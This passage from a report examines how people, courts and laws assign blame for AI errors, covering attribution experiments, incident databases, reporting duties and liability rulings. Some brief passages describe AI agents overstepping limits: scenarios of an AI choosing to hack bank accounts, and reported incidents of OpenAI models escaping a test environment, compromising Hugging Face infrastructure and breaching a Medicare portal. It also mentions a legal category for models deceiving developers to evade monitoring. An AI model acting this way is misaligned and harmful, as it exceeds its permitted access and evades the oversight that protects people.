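Only one of Nguyen's four cases, the leaked novel, involved a duty that the company had failed to meet. People blame a developer much more when they read that it was careless, according to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). Participants in the United Kingdom and the United States read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts and caused millions of dollars in losses, then rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. Versions of the story differed in who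 had chosen the crime, and some also described what the developer had done.

| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 | not mentioned |
| User orders the hacking, developer knew of the risk and released the AI anyway | 88 | 49 | 78 |
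| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer did too little safety testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Before the developer appeared, the ratings depended mainly on who had chosen to break the law. A user who ordered the hacking got far more blame than the AI that carried it out, and the ratings reversed when the AI came up with the idea itself. They were almost identical when the AI had still more independence and decided to seek money as a route to greater influence, rather than at a user's request.

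Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, with an AI giving the instruction and a person doing the hacking. When the AI ordered the crime, participants rated the person's blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. When the AI said only to "generate money quickly" and the person chose to hack, the person got 94 and the AI 26, compared with 50 for a human who had made the same vague request before the swap. People therefore blamed a human more than an AI in the same role, whether giving the instruction or carrying it out.

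Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions that mentioned it. They blamed it more than either the user or the AI when the user had made an innocent request, but less than a user who had ordered the crime. They blamed it about equally for ignoring a known danger and for failing to look for one. This is useful for accountability because it gives developers no reason to skip testing in the hope that ignorance will excuse them.

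When the user had made the innocent request, adding the developer to the story lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36. The AI's rating fell from 74 to 68, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Total blame rose from 123 when participants rated only the user and the AI to 187 when they also rated the developer, so much of the developer's blame was additional rather than taken from the other two. This increase would not have shown up if participants had divided a fixed 100% of the blame.

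The fall in the user's blame is less certain than the developer's high rating. The researchers recruited the two groups for separate studies instead of randomly assigning participants to a version of the story, and the group that read about the developer was about nine years older on average. The version with the developer also added that the user went shopping and left the AI unsupervised. That should have made the user look worse, which makes the drop more notable, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of mentioning the developer.

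More importantly, participants read that an investigation had established what the developer did wrong. Someone whose bank account has just been emptied usually has no such report. The results show that people will blame a developer they know was careless, but not that they will suspect carelessness on their own or that a developer's name on the product would be enough for them to blame it.

In a further study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool a blame rating of 79, the model 70 and the user 28. People may therefore put more blame on the part that performed the harmful action than on the model that planned it. This could matter to developers because many commercial agents combine one company's model with another company's software. However, participants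 rated the parts, not the companies that made them.

### The person closest to the machine

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

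In the best-known case, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. It concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a mobile phone. It also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators.

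In 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and prosecutors charged nobody else. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

This case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could have braked, and watching the road was the whole job. But Uber had designed that job, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, although people find it hard to stay alert while supervising a machine that usually works. Only Vasquez faced criminal punishment, but Uber suspended its road tests and reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

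Experiments suggest that people can hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's teammate is an AI rather than another person, even when nobody knows who made the mistake. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a team that processed bank loans and had, for example, discriminated against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story did not reveal which member was at fault. Participants then moved a slider between the two members to show who was responsible.

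Participants assigned about 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, to a person with an AI partner than to a person with a human partner. The difference appeared whether they were judging someone else or imagining themselves in the team. This is surprising because people usually prefer to blame others, and Joo cites earlier research in which people blamed an AI when it suited their own interests. In the first study, though, participants who imagined working with an AI rated their own responsibility at only 48, just under the midpoint, compared with 41 for those who imagined a human partner.

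Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. Participants saw the human as freer to decide than the AI, and in the second study this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. That would also explain why people judge a person with an AI partner much like the user who ordered the hacking in Carro and Lagnado's experiment. In both cases, they would see the AI as following instructions and hold the human responsible for the outcome. This explanation fits less well with the agents that companies now sell, which can work for hours without supervision. If people come to see such agents as making their own decisions, they may hold the humans who work with them less responsible.

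The slider had no position for the bank or the AI's developer, so the studies cannot show whether the extra responsibility was taken from a company's share. Participants might have put most of it on the bank if they could. The extra responsibility could matter a great deal to the loan officer, because an internal inquiry often considers only the people and systems directly involved.

### Blaming the algorithm in public

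An organisation can also encourage people to blame an AI system. Joo describes how Stanford's medical centre distributed its early COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, while some administrators and people working remotely were on the list. The centre's leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to a "very complex" algorithm. At least 100 residents protested, and some chanted "Algorithm sucks". The chant blamed the software, but the protest still put pressure on the hospital.

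Scholars often call this kind of explanation scapegoating, because it shields the people who chose, built or failed to check the system. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible and that treating it as responsible lets institutions off. But they argue that people's complaints about AI contain useful information about what went wrong, and they sort those complaints into three kinds:

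- "I don't know how it works" suggests that the system is too opaque.
- "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the organisation has given the system too much authority.
- "It should never allow that to happen" suggests that the system has crossed a moral line and that its design or use needs to change.

This is a reasonable way to read complaints, and a regulator could try it, but Killoran and Park offer no data on whether the kind of complaint matches the actual fault. A patient who says nobody could overrule the computer may be repeating what a clerk said to end the conversation. It also matters who interprets the complaints. A company that analyses its own could decide customers only need a clearer explanation, which is usually cheaper than changing the system.

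Killoran and Park use a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth as their main example. In 2023, families of deceased patients alleged that an algorithm, nH Predict, had wrongly denied care that doctors had approved. They claimed the company knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

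Stanford's leaders pointed to the algorithm, whereas UnitedHealth points to human reviewers. Both explanations draw attention away from who decided to introduce the tool and how carefully they checked it. An organisation that uses AI alongside people can emphasise human control when the public is angry at the software, and emphasise the software when a human decision looks bad. Blaming the AI is therefore only one way a company can escape scrutiny. Records of who decided what would help counter both explanations.

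People may blame an organisation that had no say in how the AI worked. AI assistants often answer questions about the news by summarising articles from broadcasters and newspapers, and they sometimes get the facts wrong. In October 2025 the BBC published research on British audiences, alongside a study of such errors that it had carried out with the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. The audience research found that people who see these errors blame news organisations as well as AI developers, even when the assistant made the mistake. The news organisation is closer to a victim than a culprit, since the assistant has attached the organisation's name to a false report. But readers who hold the news organisation responsible may complain to it, and the developer might then never hear about the error.

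## Whether errors are noticed, reported and corrected

A developer may also never hear about an error because the user missed it, and even experts miss some. Maxim Topaz, who leads a team at Columbia University developing AI for healthcare, used an AI tool to polish a scientific paper, and the tool inserted a reference to a source that did not exist. Fortune (2026) reported that Topaz learned of the error only when the journal asked about the reference a few weeks later. Correcting the reference did not fix the tool, because its developer still had to find the fault or be told about it.

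An error may go unreported because the user doesn't notice it, fixes the output and carries on, or decides it isn't worth reporting. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that an unnoticed error is in some ways the most serious kind, because it leaves no trace to prompt a review. It says experts are less exposed because they have the skills to recognise an implausible answer. But Topaz had those skills, which is one reason to doubt this, and an experiment on teachers gives another.

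### When an expert checks the AI's work

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to review a score of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. The score was deliberately wrong, and a list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the work deserved 8 and the score was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the work deserved 2 and the score was too lenient. Chance also decided whether teachers read that the score came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. They then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how much unfairness remained:

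fairness gap = |teacher's mark − deserved mark|

| Original score | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI's score | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (not significant) |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label made the remaining gap 22% larger, after adjustment for factors such as the teachers' subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by only about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. This estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis confirmed that the label mattered more for harsh scores than for lenient ones.

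The teachers corrected errors somewhat less when the score was labeled as AI-generated, but they were not very good at correcting their colleagues either. A teacher who accepted the score unchanged would have left a gap of 3. The average gap was 1.38 when the score came from a colleague, so nearly half of the error remained.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the effect by saying that people read strictness in an AI as competence. The evidence for this is mixed. A statistical analysis linked much of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. However, the teachers rated ability after marking, and on average they rated human graders as more able than the AI in both conditions. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain.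 Self-rated knowledge of AI did not reduce leniency among the Norwegian technology workers in Bigman's study either.

Leaving a harsh mark in place has the same effect on the student as excusing the error, even though the teachers who did so were not forgiving anyone and some may not have thought the mark was wrong. A student who deserved 8 and got 5 has a reason to complain but, like people in *For Me or Against Me?*, may think the mark fairer because it came from an AI. A student who deserved 2 and got 5 has no reason to report the error, so only the checker can catch it.

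Teachers rarely have a list of the right answers when they mark real work. Goulas and colleagues expected that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers rely on the AI more, or could make them rely on it less by prompting them to think for themselves. Even a teacher who corrects the AI's score may not tell anyone. Unless the software records such corrections and its developer studies them, the next student gets the same kind of wrong score.

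### How an error gets into a database

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, was inspired by aviation, where specialist investigators produce detailed accounts of what went wrong, but it has no investigators of its own. Members of the public submit news articles through a web form, and editors review them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports it held in March 2025. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and almost all the reports were in English. One prolific submitter reported stopping the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

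An error enters an incident database only if someone tells a journalist or starts a dispute, an editor finds the story worth printing, and a submitter comes across it. If the user lets the error go, none of this happens. The Air Canada chatbot's error was recorded, but only after Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal. If Moffatt had given up when the airline refused a refund, there would have been no ruling and probably no article.

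This makes the databases a poor source of evidence on the effects of leniency, because the errors people tolerate most are the most likely to be missing. In a hypothetical example, 100 errors anger people enough to reach the news, and companies respond to 60 of them. If the public grew more lenient, only the 20 worst might reach the news, and companies might respond to 16 of those. The response rate in the database would rise from 60% to 80%, even though companies had responded to almost three-quarters fewer errors.

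Records that don't rely on the news can be fuller than those that do. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has listed more than 1,400 cases over three years in which courts addressed AI errors, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's citations, and judges put their findings in writing. But the courts punish the person who filed the document, not the developer. In April, for example, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing invented cases and then cited more in the next sentence.

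### Who responds, and with what remedy

The database's editors have tagged official responses from developers and deployers since 2023. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, covering 48 incidents, but only five were official statements that a company had made on its own initiative. These five promised improvement but gave no technical detail that another developer could learn from. Many of the other reports recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators. The rest quoted companies that had answered a journalist or regulator, often to blame someone else. For example, when a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it.

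Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. One company had both built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. With just 48 incidents, that gap could be due to chance. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them deepfakes, showed a stronger pattern in the opposite direction, making up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a response. In one, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates. Public anger led parents to organise, police to investigate and legislators to promise new laws, but whoever made the image tool took no action.

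The identity of the victim may also matter. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay sent racist messages to Twitter users in 2016, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month of a later error that harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but an organisation can complain more forcefully than scattered users can. They also found no response from large technology companies when another business had deployed their language models. Such developers are as hard to reach as the unknown supplier of Air Canada's chatbot.

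Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, covered far more incidents in less depth. They took 9,705 entries from three databases, used one news article for each, and had a language model extract and classify every response the article mentioned, by the company or anyone else. The model found at least one response in about 6,900 entries. The table gives the share of those entries that mentioned each kind of response, as a range across the three databases. An entry can count in several rows.

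| Reported response | Share of entries with a response |
|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory or police action | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or another financial or market measure | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

Money appears in at most about one in six of these entries. The figures describe what journalists reported, which differs somewhat from what happened. Lawsuits are public, but companies often fix their software without telling anyone, so the table probably overstates legal action and understates repair. Some of the reported steps were only promises. Denial is probably more common than the table suggests, because journalists seldom write about companies that keep quiet.

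The model found no response in the other 2,803 entries, 29% of the total. The same label covered articles that described no AI incident, so this is not a count of ignored errors. The share ranged from 5% in the AI Incident Database to 35% in the much larger collection run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty to report could make public anger unnecessary. The main duties aimed at AI developers are in three laws, whose status as of December 2026 is described below.

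| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | Little practical effect until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Applies |
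| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 is the broadest of these. According to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, a "serious incident" under the Act is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
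- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Reporting therefore comes with a duty to correct, which voluntary complaints cannot impose. The penalty for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

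Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems those are. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The reasons given in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, and do not include public leniency towards AI.

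Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* explains. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

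California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has a much higher threshold of harm. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The first two are loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but these count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, but with a shorter reporting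 deadline.

Most of the errors in the experiments and disputes described so far fall below these thresholds. Nobody had to report Moffatt's C$650 loss, and nobody would have to report Topaz's invented reference or a mistaken coupon code. The thresholds also apply to one incident at a time. A chatbot that cost a million customers $20 each would do $20 million of damage, far below California's $1 billion threshold. Errors like these become known only if customers complain, so tolerance can protect a developer most in these cases.

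Leniency towards algorithms is best documented in cases of discrimination. A discriminatory hiring system could breach fundamental rights and so require a report under Article 73, but the EU has postponed the rules for hiring systems, among others, until December 2027. Even then, the reporting deadline will start only once the provider or deployer knows about the incident, which may depend on a rejected applicant complaining.

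### OpenAI's published cases

A developer can also publish its failures voluntarily. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

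OpenAI published nineteen cases, many more than the five official statements that Richards and colleagues found in the whole AI Incident Database. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many it left out. It also chose when to publish them, and the Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

The law might not have required disclosure of the Hugging Face incident. In California, it would have counted as a reportable loss of control only if it had killed or injured someone. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it was reportable under the EU Act but that future incidents may not be. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The EU was then investigating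 OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In November the European Commission was questioning both companies, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Publishing the cases did not by itself make OpenAI accountable in Bovens's sense, but an investigation could.

A company that publishes its failures also risks looking more dangerous than a less open rival. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents and publishes 19, while another has 200 and publishes two. Anyone who judges by the published numbers will think the first developer is almost ten times as dangerous, although it had a tenth as many incidents. If the public punishes companies for the failures they disclose, companies have a commercial reason to disclose less, so a more forgiving public might learn about more failures.

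### Protecting people who report mistakes

US aviation encourages people to report errors by limiting the penalties they face. Since 1976, the space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes names before sharing them. NASA runs it because crews were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator that could take away their licences. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

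The system has collected well over a million reports, but that total does not show how many people would have reported anyway. In Denmark, a 2001 law protected aviation staff from punishment for errors they reported and kept the reports confidential. Danish air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection from blame does not explain the whole increase. Still, such a large rise suggests that fear had kept many errors hidden.

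The University of Michigan's health system began to investigate errors promptly, tell patients what had happened, and offer compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Spending on compensation fell by more than half. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may have caused only part of the drop. The study also doesn't show whether patients were better off. Lower payments could mean fewer injuries and quicker settlements, or injured people accepting less than a court would have given them.

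In aviation and medicine, protecting the individual who reports an error does not protect the organisation from liability. A pilot who reports a mistake may keep a licence, but passengers hurt in an accident can still sue the airline. At Michigan, the hospital admitted the error and paid. AI law can make the same distinction, and SB 53 partly does. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers, while a large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

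A US law of 2005 keeps certain safety reports out of court to encourage hospitals to analyse their errors, which protects the hospital as well as its staff. Patients' own medical records can still be used as evidence, so a victim can still prove what happened. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to protect an engineer's candid account of a failure but not the system's logs. California has gone further towards secrecy by exempting developers' incident reports from its public records law. That may make developers more candid with the state, but a customer harmed by the same fault cannot use the report to support a claim.

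Public leniency towards AI differs from all of these schemes. A pilot has to report to get protection, but people excuse a chatbot without asking for anything in exchange. The leniency also goes to the wrong party. A chatbot has no licence to lose, and customers' calm reaction to an error does not protect the engineer who knows about the fault from an angry manager. A company that keeps quiet about an error needs no leniency if nobody finds out, and if people do find out, it gets the same leniency as a company that reported the error.

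## How public expectations enter liability decisions

When the victim of an AI error seeks compensation, a court may have to decide whether the company is liable. Public tolerance of AI errors could reduce what companies pay in damages. Victims who accept an error don't sue, lawyers turn down cases they expect a jury to dislike, and jurors who excuse the AI may excuse its maker too. Tolerance could also affect how the law applies, because some legal tests depend on what people are entitled to expect of a product. If everyone knows that chatbots make things up, a company can argue that nobody was entitled to expect the truth from one. That argument could succeed even before a judge who has no sympathy for AI.

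### What the legal tests ask

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. When the claim is over a product, the victim must show that the manufacturer did not use ordinary care in planning or designing it, according to Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms*. Public expectations have little direct effect on that question, but they can affect how a court sees the victim. Courts often reduce compensation when the victim was also careless, and trusting an AI system without checking it looks more careless the better known it is that such systems err. Moffatt's win against Air Canada depended on tribunal member Christopher Rivers finding that it was reasonable to rely on the airline's chatbot.

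Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, however careful the manufacturer was. A court still has to decide whether the product was defective, and some US states use the consumer-expectations test to do so. Under this test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, given what people in the community generally know. For example, a kitchen knife is not defective just because it is sharp, since people know that knives cut.

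Many states replace or supplement the consumer-expectations test with a risk-utility test, which is based on whether the manufacturer could have reduced the danger with a safer design at a reasonable cost. In 1994 California's Supreme Court restricted the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, which may exclude language models.

In the European Union, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The word "entitled" makes this test different from the American one, at least as written.

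| Test | What the court asks | How common knowledge that AI errs could help the company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Did the company take reasonable care? | The victim may look careless for relying on the AI |
| Consumer expectations (US) | Was the product more dangerous than ordinary consumers expect? | It lowers the standard directly |
| Risk-utility (US) | Was a safer design available at a reasonable cost? | It has little direct effect |
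| Entitled expectations (EU) | Did the product provide the safety a person is entitled to expect? | It helps only if it changes what people are entitled to |

### The new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether on a device or in the cloud, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds an AI system can therefore be strictly liable as its manufacturer. So can a company whose model is a component of someone else's product, if the model made that product defective.

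Several other revisions address software that changes after it is sold. For as long as a manufacturer controls a product, it remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce or that it fails to fix with security updates. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning. They can also order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective. This rule on evidence may help victims who don't know how a model works more than the definition of a defect does.

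But the directive covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a European in Moffatt's position would need another law to recover the price of a ticket, as would a job applicant challenging a biased hiring system.

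### Whether knowing that AI errs lowers the standard

What people expect of a product can differ from what they are entitled to expect. People in a town with dirty tap water learn to boil it, but they are still entitled to clean water. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI startup Oumi, which found that the summaries above Google's search results were correct 91% of the time. Someone who reads this will expect about one summary in eleven to be wrong. A person who takes the wrong dose of a medicine because of a summary may still have been entitled to something more reliable.

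The American consumer-expectations test is closer to what people actually expect, while the EU test is closer to what they are entitled to expect. The recitals of the new directive, which guide judges but are not binding like its articles, refer to the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. They also state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under that approach, a small-print warning about possible mistakes would do little to protect a developer from liability. An honest description of what a product is for could still help considerably, because judges also consider how a company presents its product. For example, a phrasebook app that mistranslates a menu would be judged differently from a hospital interpreting app that mistranslates an allergy.

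In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the 1985 directive, the court separated the two kinds of expectation. People who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions sued the suppliers. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the virus, and for part of the period no test could detect it. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was still entitled to expect uninfected blood, because it had neither known of the risk nor accepted it.

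Burton's reasoning leaves room for risks that the public knows about and accepts, and an AI company would try to rely on that. It could show public knowledge more easily than the blood suppliers could, because chatbots carry warnings and many users have caught one in a mistake. Its case on acceptance would be weaker, since a clerk whose employer requires the use of an AI system may know that it errs without having agreed to bear the losses. It is uncertain how far courts would accept this argument, because later English judges have criticised parts of Burton's approach and no EU court has to follow it.

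Another practical objection to letting actual expectations set the standard is that a company could reduce its liability by selling an unreliable product for long enough that people got used to it. Public tolerance would become a legal defence, and it would be strongest for the companies with the worst products.

### Two courts on the same defence

Two recent rulings, one American and one German, directly address the argument that users know AI can be wrong. Both concern reputation rather than physical safety, so neither applies the product tests above, but both depend on how people understand AI output.

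In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the ruling, in which Judge Cason concluded that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed ChatGPT's accusation without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had received repeated warnings about it. The lawsuit he asked about was more recent than the information in that version of ChatGPT, and within 90 minutes he knew that the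 accusation was false.

Cason gave two further reasons, and Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, points out that each of the three was enough to defeat the claim:

- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake no matter how careful it was, which is strict liability and not negligence.
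- Walters had no damages to recover, having conceded that the false accusation caused no actual loss.

OpenAI would therefore have won without any warnings. But the warnings helped it twice, since Cason also counted them among the efforts showing that OpenAI had not acted with "actual malice", the higher degree of fault that a public figure must prove. Walters had objected to this kind of defence in a brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), that compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by admitting it may not be true.

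AEI, an American think tank, published a defence of the ruling, arguing that it encourages AI companies to disclose their products' problems. That is a fair point about specific disclosures, but a general warning that any answer may be wrong is much less useful, because it takes the company almost no effort and doesn't tell the user which answer to doubt. Goldman was dismissive of the lawsuit but still saw that if such warnings are enough to defeat liability, bringing this kind of claim is pointless. Goldman also noted that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge its care.

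Riehl saw the warnings, but it was Walters's reputation that was at stake. Relying on the warnings still makes some sense in defamation, because a lie that nobody believes does little damage. The same reasoning would make no sense if a self-driving car hit a pedestrian after its owner had clicked "I agree". Tedone expects the court's reasoning to become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more, regardless of disclaimers.

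A year later a German court rejected much the same defence. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), which can be appealed despite its name, concerns two publishers in Munich. In January 2026, a search for one publisher's name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies, a connection that none of the pages it linked to made.

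Google argued at the hearing that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can check the links. The judges accepted that this might be true but still held Google responsible. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The summary made sense on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges also observed that the feature would be much less useful if people generally thought it unreliable and had to check every link.

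The judgment bars Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2026).

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Riehl was one experienced reader who did not believe the story, while anyone in Germany could have seen the summary, whose text carried no warning. Walters sought damages and had to prove fault, whereas the publishers sought only an order to stop, which German law allows without proof of fault. The Munich judgment awarded the publishers no compensation, but it required the company to stop the error from recurring, which damages alone would not have secured for Walters.

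German courts do not yet agree with one another either. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected a perfume distributor's trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results about imitation scents. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges emphasised that users understand such answers as summaries of other people's websites. This argument from public expectations helped the search company.

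In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability and lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm alongside the Munich one. The list leaves out Berlin, so "convergence" is too strong. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could settle part of the disagreement.

### How jurors and judges treat automated systems

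Most of the experimental evidence on liability for physical injury suggests that the public is not lenient. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments on crashes in which a self-driving car was not at fault, such as collisions caused by another driver. Participants still held the self-driving car's manufacturer more liable than the maker of a human-driven car in the same position. De Freitas and colleagues propose that a self-driving car draws people's attention, so they imagine what it might have done to avoid the crash, which they seldom do for an ordinary car.

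Professional judges seem to share the suspicion. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski reports that 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an accident in the same circumstances. They also treated identical injuries as more serious when the self-driving vehicle had caused them. Marchant (2020) had already warned that manufacturers could often lose cases over crashes their vehicles were not responsible for.

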